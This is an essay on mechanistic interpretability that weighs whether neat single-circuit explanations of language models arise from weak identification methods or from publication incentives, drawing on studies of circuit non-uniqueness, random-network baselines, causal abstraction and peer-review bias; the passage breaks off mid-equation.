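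The most complete explanation of a model's answer would be a record of every calculation that produced it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses this record to show that an explanation can be accurate, precise and testable and still be bad. The record doesn't compress the calculations or help predict the model's answer to any other input.

They draw on the philosophy of science to say what a good explanation needs. To count as mechanistic interpretability at all, an explanation must describe the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace causes step by step and make predictions that could turn out false. Researchers can then compare the explanations that qualify by their "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true:

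| Tradition | Virtues |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | Accuracy (fitting the observations), precision (making narrow, risky predictions) and prior plausibility. Accuracy divides into descriptiveness, which concerns single observations, and co-explanation, which concerns several together. Precision divides in the same way into power and unification. |
| Thomas Kuhn | Consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness (predicting observations that were not available when the explanation was made), as well as accuracy and unification |
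| Karl Popper and David Deutsch | Falsifiability, and being hard to vary (nobody can easily adjust the explanation to fit awkward results) |
| Laws of nature | Appeal to general principles that hold for neural networks |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. They distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions, conciseness is the length of its description, and complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. "One head copies the name" and "one head copies the name, except in these twenty situations" are equally parsimonious, but the second takes much longer to state. Their scheme gives a middling mark to methods that measure simplicity only by parsimony. A single-mechanism explanation is simple by this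 weak measure but may not be simple by the other two.

Their formula for being hard to vary shows when leaving something out makes sense. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a circuit takes 100 bits to describe and that the logarithm (to base 2) of its accuracy is −500, so it scores −600. Describing a backup head would take another 20 bits. If that raised the logarithm only to −490, the score would fall to −610, and the researcher should leave the head out. If it raised the logarithm to −450, the score would improve to −570, and the original explanation was too simple.

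Whether an explanation can leave out a component depends on which data it has to account for. The name circuit's backup heads add little to an account of ordinary sentences, but an explanation without them would wrongly predict that ablating the name mover heads ruins the model's performance on the task. Someone who wants to know how the model usually finishes the sentence can ignore the backups, but someone who hopes to disable the behaviour has to take them into account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people with different purposes will weigh the virtues of an explanation differently. Readers can only do so if they know what was omitted, so this argument supports simplifying an explanation as long as the paper reports what was left out.

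Lindsey and colleagues simplify their explanations of Claude's behaviour and state the limits of doing so. Their method replaces part of Claude with a more interpretable approximation, and their graphs include "error nodes" that mark what the approximation fails to capture. They warn that their diagrams are subjective simplifications, and they let readers explore the larger graphs. In one case, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows an intermediate step, Texas, and when the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". They also report that a shortcut operates alongside this two-step reasoning. A summary that mentioned only the two steps would be easier to remember, but it would wrongly suggest that a single mechanism produces the answer.

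Ayonrinde and Jaburi also grade four existing methods. Clustering inputs or activations does badly because it doesn't trace causes. Sparse autoencoders account for accuracy and simplicity, but researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without much justification, which makes the explanations too easy to adjust. Circuits do well on accuracy and causes, only moderately on simplicity, and poorly on fruitfulness, unification and general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour the fourth method, compact proofs, which turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of how well the model performs. A better explanation gives a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof, although nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

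These grades are two people's judgements about methods, and a particular paper can do better than its method's grade. Wang and colleagues, for example, predicted that a second mention of Mary would confuse the model. Still, the low grades for circuits are a problem for anyone who defends circuits as early science. Early results are valuable because they lead to new predictions and general principles, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi find circuits weakest in those two respects.

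### Behaviours that may really be simple

If a model uses few parts for some task, a simple explanation of that task is correct. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for such cases without choosing the tasks first. They ran ten million passages of text through Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, and searched for small groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced its predictions together. They then tested the groups by ablating them on new passages.

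One group of six neurons helps the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six neurons it becomes "crucial". Across 8,000 passages ending in "an", the model gave its top prediction an average probability of 0.57, and removing the group changed this probability by 0.42 on average. Removing all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers changed it by only 0.08 on average. The ten were the group of six and four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all passages.

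This is strong evidence that some simple explanations are true, though even here the number of neurons is an incomplete description. The six neurons are quite redundant, so removing any one of them does almost no damage.

Such groups explained much less of the model's general behaviour. Limited to 128 neurons each, they accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new passages, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues point out that the remaining passages may involve computations that need many neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups. A behaviour spread over thousands of neurons could still follow a single direction. The figures therefore don't measure how many behaviours have one mechanism, but they don't support the idea that a few neurons are usually enough.

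The apparent number of parts also depends on the tools. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the same family of models matches verbs to subjects, as in "the parents are". Measuring the neurons' own activity gave circuits about 100 times smaller than measuring the mixed output of the block they belong to. When the researchers also used a better method of ranking neurons, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, although circuits made of individual neurons had generally been believed too large to be useful. A complicated result, like a simple one, may therefore be produced by the tool. Their main test used four sentence templates, so it doesn't show how many neurons agreement needs in freer text.

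### Rewards for overturning a clean story

Arora and colleagues presented their result as a challenge to a common belief, and ICML published it. Critics of simple explanations can succeed in the same way. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, which reported poor results for interpretability methods, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite three papers from 2021 to 2024 on how explanations can mislead. If conferences do reward novelty, a well-known simple explanation also gives researchers an opportunity to publish a refutation.

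This weakens the case against incentives, but only for famous claims. Refuting an obscure circuit brings little credit, and so does confirming a famous one or reporting that it is 80% right. Rewarding novelty could therefore produce many bold claims and bold refutations but few modest corrections. Arora and colleagues' paper is also poor evidence that reviewers like untidy results, since it found small circuits where researchers had believed they were sprawling. Reviewers would have had reason to accept it whether they favoured surprising results or tidy ones.

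### What would count against this view

The defence of simple explanations does not depend on their carrying over to new behaviours, so a failure there does not refute it. Failures on fresh examples of the behaviour an explanation was meant to cover would be more damaging, especially if they happened often. So would laboratory records showing that researchers had seen exceptions and left them out of their papers, because the defence depends on readers learning what has been left out.

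The early-science explanation can also be tested over time. If researchers report clean results because they began with easy tasks, their explanations should become more mixed as they move to harder ones, except where better tools reveal a simpler explanation. If papers on long, open-ended tasks report single mechanisms as often as papers on finishing a sentence did, and independent checks keep finding mechanisms that the newer papers missed, the field's youth will no longer explain the pattern.

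## The case that the methods, not the incentives, are at fault

People who blame the methods think false but clean explanations would keep appearing without any career pressure, because the usual tests often can't distinguish them from true ones. Suppose an interpretability researcher with a permanent post, plenty of computing power and no interest in prizes finds a small circuit that passes every standard test. If a dozen other circuits would have passed the same tests, she could honestly report the wrong one. On this view, much of the field is in her position.

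### When the evidence fits only one explanation

Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine its value. If two people stand on a scale together and it shows 150 kilograms, they might weigh 70 and 80, or 60 and 90. Weighing them together a thousand more times won't show which pair is right, but weighing one of them alone will.

Formally, let $\theta$ be the unknown and $P_\theta$ the distribution of observations that it would produce. The unknown is identifiable if

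$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

so any two different answers would eventually show up as a difference in the data. The scale fails this condition, because both pairs of weights produce the same readings.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, apply the idea to explanations of AI models. They start with a collection $\mu$ of questions about the model, such as how its output would change if someone ablated a certain head. They add a set of admissible explanations, for instance all possible circuits, and a measure $D$ of how far an explanation's answer is from the truth. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is then

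$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(C),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $C$ is the model together with the inputs of interest, $q(C)$ is the true answer to question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation implies. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, leaving aside differences that everyone agrees to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions as well as the model. A new kind of experiment can separate two explanations that used to be tied, just as weighing one person alone does.

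### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues therefore trained networks small enough for a computer to list nearly all their circuits. Their main example network computes "exclusive or" (XOR). It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

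A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that both inputs are not 1. It could also check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Both methods give the same outputs, so a researcher has to look inside the network to learn which one it uses and which neurons carry it out.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then asked what the parts of each one do. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates, finding an average of 535.8 readings per circuit and 45,543 in all.

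A single circuit can have many interpretations. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5. Both interpretations fit all the data, and each allows different interpretations of the next layer, so the number of possible interpretations grows with each layer.

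They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for it. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. A match counted as perfect only if, whenever they changed the activations that supposedly held one of the algorithm's intermediate results, the output changed as it would in the algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. The circuit figures are undercounts because the search skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly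 encouraging, since a language model has to fit many tasks into its weights.

The raw counts probably overstate the practical problem. A circuit did not have to be minimal to pass, so some of the 85 may be smaller circuits with extra parts that do nothing. Accepting only the smallest circuit would remove those. But Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation by simplicity in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node justifies rejecting an entirely different explanation.

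They also concede that toy networks differ drastically from language models. As a step towards realism, they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This is only a small step, because they had made those layers tiny so that they could search them.

### The salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Casper criticized the early Circuits articles for the same omission.

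*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an equivalent for AI. The researchers took BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and replaced its weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and recorded its activations. Several of the main patterns of variation in these activations correlated with whether the review was favourable. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not seen. Someone who saw only these results could have concluded that BERT represents sentiment.

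Some of those correlations may be luck, as the salmon's were, but a probe can also predict sentiment from an untrained network for reasons other than luck. The network still turns different words into different numbers, so the probe can learn that the numbers produced by "awful" go with bad reviews. Its predictions are really better than chance, but not because of anything the model learned. Correcting for the number of tests removed the salmon's correlations, but it would not remove this kind of false finding.

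The remedy they propose is a random-network baseline, which means running the same analysis on copies of the model with random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained model and $T^{(b)}$ is the score on the $b$-th of $B$ random copies, the estimated p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

A small value means that random copies rarely score as well as the trained model.

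They tried the test on three uses of probes, with 20 random copies each time, and it removed many apparent findings but kept some. For sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed. The third probe estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small open language model. For this probe, they randomised only the layers that process the model's initial representations of words, leaving those representations intact, and the trained model's final layers passed.

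The sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the test compared it with only 20 random copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If even one copy matches the trained model, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095, and the layer fails at the usual 5% level. BERT's advantage over the random copies also grew in the later layers. A strict correction for testing twelve layers would require at least 239 copies, since the p-value would have to be below about 0.0042.

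Beating a random network is also "a very low bar", as Méloux and colleagues admit. It suggests that training produced something the method can detect, but it doesn't show which of two circuits is the better explanation when both beat the baseline.

### An algorithm that fits any model

Researchers turned to interventions partly because probes can detect information that a model never uses. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm and checks whether interventions on the model have the effects that the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can pass this test too easily.

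Their algorithm for the name task has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the order is A, B, B, so the answer is A (Mary). If the order were A, B, A, the answer would be B. To test whether a model works this way, the researcher runs it on two sentences and uses an alignment map to translate its activations into new coordinates. The researcher then copies the coordinates that supposedly hold the order from one run into the other, translates the result back into activations, and checks whether the model gives the name the algorithm predicts. The proportion of successes is the interchange intervention accuracy.

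Researchers usually allow only linear alignment maps, which amount to rotating the coordinates, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any map is allowed, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network loses no information about what it read.
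3. In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. If every sentence has its own activations, a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. For each pair of sentences, it supplies activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The researcher then credits the model with solving a task that the map solved.

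A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on Pythia models of several sizes. The maps reached 100% accuracy on the name task even when the models had random weights. Models with random weights can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, and the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

These results do not show that causal abstraction always fails. The perfect scores on random models required non-linear maps. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their scores broadly followed the model's progress at the task. The non-linear maps failed on test sentences with names absent from their training data, so a careful researcher could catch the error by testing with new names. But some information in neural networks seems to be stored non-linearly, and a linear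 map may miss it. Allowing only linear maps assumes something about how the model stores information that the test itself does not establish.

### Two parts that can each do the job

Even a direct experiment on the model's own components can identify the wrong cause. Suppose that heads A and B can each supply the right name, and that the model needs only one of them. Head C gives the right name a small extra push. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three heads, with 1 meaning present and 0 meaning removed, and let the logit difference be

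$$F = 3 \cdot \max(a, b) + 0.5\,c$$

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | – |
| A | 3.5 | 0 |
| B | 3.5 | 0 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 3.0 |

A team that removes one head at a time will report that only C matters to the behaviour. Its measurements will be correct but its conclusion will be wrong, because removing A and B together does six times as much damage as removing C. The team could discover this by testing every pair of heads, which would take 10,296 experiments in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads. If three heads could each produce the behaviour alone, only removing all three together would reveal it, and there are 487,344 sets of three.

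Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022, when backup heads took over from the name movers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that the problem was not limited to GPT-2 small. At Google DeepMind, they tested a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete played.

"The Hydra Effect" measured two things for each layer of a language model: how much the layer's output directly raised the score of the model's answer, and how much that score fell when the layer was ablated. One would expect the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. Ablating the attention heads in layer 18, for example, made those in layer 20 contribute more. The paper named this effect after the monster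 that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Later attention heads provided only part of the compensation. Some late blocks of neurons normally lower the score of the model's favoured answer, and they lowered it less once the heads that supported it were removed. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

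McGrath and colleagues also raised the question of which layer is responsible for the behaviour if layer 18 supplies the answer in the intact model and layer 20 supplies it after an ablation. Better measurement alone won't answer that question.

### Larger models, and some unique answers

The counts for toy networks left open whether real language models have unique circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they do. The researchers searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could do the name task on its own, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits they found have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each gets the answer right every time. The circuits share only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%, which is about what chance would produce.

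Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task during normal operation, unlike backups that activate after damage. Their figures don't fully establish this. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though the second circuit lost only the 96 connections it shared with the first. Removing head A in the worked example had no such effect. Those shared connections may be essential, or the rest of the model may interfere with the second circuit. The search, which optimises each set of connections to do the task, may also have assembled a solution that the intact model doesn't use. In each case, an author who found only one of these circuits would have thought it was the whole answer.

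Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a single-author preprint on small models, gives a clearer case of an explanation that passes the usual checks and is still misleading. Yavuz selected twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter when the model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded questions and for new ones. Yavuz then replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the answers barely changed. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, with no sign of information about any particular city. A researcher who had run only the earlier tests could naturally have reported that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

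In a second experiment, on three other small models, Yavuz used questions that need two steps, such as naming the enemy of the main character in *The Lion King*. In 28 of the 32 cases he tested, altering twelve selected neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer (in this example, Simba) to the final one (Scar). He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

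Exhaustive searches sometimes find a unique answer, at least when the units are whole attention heads and the pass mark is fixed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined the name task in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting points. In each of the five, exactly one pair out of all 144 heads was enough to carry the information the task depends on. GPT-2 small needed three heads. But a circuit that is unique in one model may still be wrong for another that performs almost equally well.

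The choice of unit also affects how stable and how task-specific a circuit is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components stay much the same across examples of a task, but different tasks share many components. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. A researcher could therefore get a stable circuit or a specific one by choosing the unit, without learning which is the better description.

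Two circuits that look different may also implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that non-uniqueness seems to persist in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but it describes the competing circuits as "structurally distinct but functionally interchangeable". If so, a paper that describes any one of them may get the mechanism right and only the location wrong. Méloux and colleagues similarly accept that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts and controls the model well enough. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities and make the same predictions. But this defence doesn't help someone who wants to disable a behaviour, because they need to know about every circuit that can produce it.

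### What the methods leave unexplained

Weak tests explain how wrong explanations pass, but not why so many of them are neat. Some of the 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network must be neater than others, and a researcher who picked one at random would often get a messy one, so something else must lead researchers to choose neat ones.

Career rewards could lead researchers to report too many clean explanations, but so could the methods. Many circuit searches penalise size, and Chen and colleagues observe that benchmarks such as MIB reward circuits that do the task with as few components as possible. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods return a single circuit for each task, even though different versions of one task can produce circuits that overlap little and reproduce one another's behaviour poorly. Psychology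 may also contribute. Méloux and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer one coherent account and find rival explanations unsettling. A researcher with a permanent post would use the same software and share the same preference, so she would probably still report too many clean explanations.

Incentives become more relevant once she has her first circuit. Her evidence shows that *a* circuit can do the task, and she errs when she calls it *the* circuit. Her methods don't require her to make that claim or to stop looking. Chen and colleagues found their second circuit by searching for one unlike the first, and researchers have less reason to do that extra work when their first result is already publishable.

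Incentives may also help explain why known weaknesses persist. Researchers were comparing probes with untrained networks by 2018, and they have known about backup heads since 2022. Some of the remedies are easy to carry out. A researcher with a laptop can train a simple probe on 20 random copies of a small model, and Yavuz managed 4,096 subsets as a single author. When a paper leaves out an easy, well-known check, a lack of suitable methods is a poor explanation, though the cause may be habit or ignorance as well as ambition. But nobody yet knows how to list all the valid circuits in a large language model, and better incentives would not immediately change that.

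The two accounts also lead to different predictions. If the methods are mainly at fault, researchers who gain nothing from a clean result should make nearly as many false claims as others using the same tests. Better tests should also reduce the errors, even if careers still depend on publication. If incentives are mainly at fault, many authors will skip the better tests or report only the ones their explanation passed. In either case, the publication filter described earlier would still affect how many clean claims reach readers.

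## Do reviewers and editors favour clean, positive results?

The case against incentives depends on clean explanations being easier to publish than untidy ones. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have tested a similar idea, that reviewers prefer positive results, which support a hypothesis or show an effect. But an untidy explanation can also be a positive result, such as when a team finds three mechanisms behind a behaviour. A team gets a negative result when it searches for a circuit and finds none.

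| Finding | Positive result? | Single mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| One circuit produces the behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Three mechanisms produce it together | Yes | No |
| A search finds no circuit | No | No |
| A published circuit fails on new prompts | Yes for the critic, no for the original claim | No |

Most of the evidence compares positive results with negative ones, so it is only indirect evidence on whether reviewers favour clean explanations. A paper that explains a behaviour with one circuit and a paper that explains it with three mechanisms both report positive results, so reviewers whose only preference is for positive results should treat them alike.

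### Two versions of one paper

Researchers may be good at choosing hypotheses that turn out to be true, so a high share of positive results among published papers doesn't establish that reviewers and editors prefer them. In an experiment published in 2010, Emerson, Leopold and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a clinical trial. All the imaginary patients received an antibiotic before surgery, and half continued to receive it for another 24 hours. The researchers wrote two versions of the manuscript, identical except that one reported that one treatment worked better and the other reported no difference. They randomly assigned the versions to 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, and 210 sent back reviews.

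These reviewers recommended publishing the positive version 97.3% of the time and the no-difference version 80.0% of the time. The gap came mostly from one journal. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the rates were 98% and 71% at that journal and 97% and 90% at the other, where the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers also gave the positive version's methods section a higher score, although the two sections were identical. The researchers had planted five errors in each version, and reviewers found an average of 0.85 in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. If reviewers of circuit papers behave similarly, they will check clean explanations less closely and miss more of their mistakes.

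A later experiment in psychology found a weaker preference. In *Metascience on Peer Review*, Elson, Huff and Utz describe adding an invented abstract to the real submissions for a conference they were organising. *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, by the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic, reports that the 127 reviewers scored it about one point higher out of ten when its result was statistically significant. The organisers doubted that a difference of this size would noticeably change what the conference accepted. They also found no preference for original studies over replications. Neuroskeptic, who gave the conference's keynote speech, points out that these reviewers may have been unusually aware of publication bias. But they had only 300 words to judge, so the result may have counted for more than it would in a full paper.

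A third experiment, in economics, measured what researchers believe about publishing. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra and his colleagues (2023) showed four short study descriptions to about 500 economists from leading departments. They randomly made each study's main finding either large or close to zero (a null result), but kept the precision of the estimate the same. The economists thought a null result made a study 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, a fall of about a quarter. They also rated null studies lower for quality and importance. Journal editors penalised null results by a similar amount.

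Chopra and his colleagues also tested whether a preference for surprising results could explain the penalty. They told some economists that experts had predicted a large effect, which made a null result surprising, and the penalty grew by 6.3 points. This counts against the idea that a surprising result is enough to please reviewers. In a separate experiment, PhD students and other junior researchers judged null results to be much less precise than positive ones, even though they had the same information about the precision of both. Reviewers in interpretability could similarly mistake several overlapping mechanisms for a sign that the team had failed to isolate the right one, but none of these experiments tested that.

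In the earlier publication-filter example, making clean results three times as likely to appear as mixed ones raised their share from 45% to 71%. Emerson and colleagues' two recommendation rates differ by a factor of only about 1.2. If the same ratio applied to clean and mixed results, the clean share would rise from 45% to 50%. Reviewers with a preference this mild could not by themselves produce a literature made up mostly of clean explanations.

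### What happens before a paper reaches reviewers

In the experiment by Emerson and colleagues, the positive and negative manuscripts were equally good, which may not be true of real submissions. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real medical manuscripts. After adjusting for study characteristics and quality, it found that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results as for negative ones (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96). The data are compatible with either no preference or nearly twice the odds for positive results. Researchers may also have submitted only their strongest negative studies, which would hide some of the reviewers' bias.

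In *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) studied several stages of the publication process at one journal, using over 20,000 test statistics from about 700 manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources* between 2013 and 2018. Economists conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% or 10% of the time. If authors adjust their analyses until their results cross one of these thresholds, too many results will fall just beyond it.

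The submitted manuscripts already contained such a cluster. Editors reduced it slightly, because the papers they rejected without review had more of these borderline results than the ones they sent to reviewers. Reviewers, however, were more favourable to papers with significant results. Overall, peer review hardly changed the distribution. About 60% of the rejected papers later appeared elsewhere, so rejection often delayed a result without preventing its publication. Brodeur and colleagues caution that some authors may have already revised their papers to satisfy reviewers at other journals.

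They also surveyed economists anonymously. Within the past five years, roughly 30% had abandoned a study or decided not to submit a paper because of null results. About half had at least once reported only some of the outcomes or analyses they studied, and 26% had changed a hypothesis to fit the results. Brodeur and colleagues cite similar evidence from Franco and colleagues (2014), who followed 221 planned survey experiments. Strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up, and 40 points more likely to be published.

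In economics, then, authors did much of the filtering before any reviewer saw the work. Incentives may still have caused this. Brodeur and colleagues found suggestive evidence that authors held back null results because they expected editors and reviewers to care about statistical significance. An interpretability researcher who expects reviewers to dislike a messy circuit could drop the project for the same reason, even if the reviewers would have accepted the paper.

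Registered reports are a way to remove both kinds of filter. Researchers submit their question and methods before they have any results, and if reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 published registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

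The gap of 52 points is much larger than reviewers' preferences in the randomised experiments would suggest, but it has several causes. Registered reports stop reviewers from rejecting papers for disappointing results, and they give authors less reason to hide those results or rework an analysis. Authors may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, including other people's findings that they want to replicate. Scheel and colleagues therefore describe reduced publication bias and fewer false positives as plausible causes, but don't claim to have measured either separately.

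A journal can also isolate the reviewers' role more directly by withholding a finished study's results from them. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a trial of this at *BMC Psychology*, in which reviewers first assessed only the rationale and methods.

### Evidence from machine learning

Machine learning researchers often complain that negative results are hard to publish, but few support this with counts. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) says that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, and cites the general literature on publication bias. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) says that students hesitate to report negative results when they expect a paper without a record-breaking score to fail. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) is a position paper meant to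 start a discussion, so it is better evidence of concern than of reviewers' behaviour.

*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) reports that in a neighbouring field of applied machine learning, 79% of papers claiming to beat standard methods used weak versions of those methods for comparison. This suggests that reviewers let through poorly supported positive claims, but not that they turned away well-supported negative ones. Authors and reviewers may both be responsible, and *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) notes that their contributions are hard to separate.

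*Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022) scored papers by stance, from negative to positive, and compared their acceptance rates. Very negative papers were accepted more often than the overall rate of 26.7%, and papers in the broad middle less often. The rate rose slightly again for very positive papers, which had a better chance of acceptance from 2007 to 2014 than from 2015 to 2021.

This is some evidence against the view that machine learning reviewers simply dislike negativity. However, a negative stance is different from a negative result, since a paper can attack a popular method with striking evidence. The pattern fits the earlier suggestion that rewards for novelty produce bold claims and bold refutations but few modest corrections. But the study did not assign stances at random, so other differences between the papers may explain the pattern. For instance, people who write forceful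 critiques may be more experienced, and papers in the middle may be weaker for unrelated reasons.

Competition for places could magnify the effect of a small preference for clean results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that NeurIPS accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions in 2021, or 25.6%. Suppose that reviewers' scores follow a bell curve and that untidy explanations score 0.37 standard deviations lower on average, the same gap as in the economists' quality ratings for null results. If the conference accepts 25.6% of clean papers, it will accept about 15% of untidy ones. Clean papers would be 1.7 times as likely to get in, and in the publication-filter example their published share would rise from 45% to 58%. This calculation assumes that reviewers prefer clean papers, which is still in question, but it illustrates why a difference in scores that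 hardly matters at a journal that accepts most submissions might matter at a selective conference.

Conference decisions are also erratic. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) gives the example of a paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and that won a best paper award at another leading conference, ICLR, in 2025. The rejected paper's senior author said that its key contributions had not changed significantly. Such randomness would make a modest preference for clean papers hard to detect in acceptance records.

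Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to express the distortion of a scientific literature as one number, the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan takes these shares as roughly 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56. The paper offers similar estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology but none for machine learning. A gap calculated for interpretability would not measure what reviewers prefer, because fallible methods would also contribute to it. In the publication-filter example, 45% of results look clean but only 30% of behaviours have one mechanism, so fallible methods alone would produce a gap of 0.15. Adding the filter would raise the gap to 0.30.

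### A model of authors and reviewers

In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use game theory to study how authors and reviewers might encourage each other's short cuts. In their model, authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around what reviewers will reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between assessing a paper carefully and relying on signals of merit that take little effort to judge, such as its presentation. Both groups gradually adopt whichever choice benefits them more.

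If $y$ is the share of reviews that rely on cheap signals, the advantage of acceptance-oriented research is

$$D_A(y) = \alpha + \beta y$$

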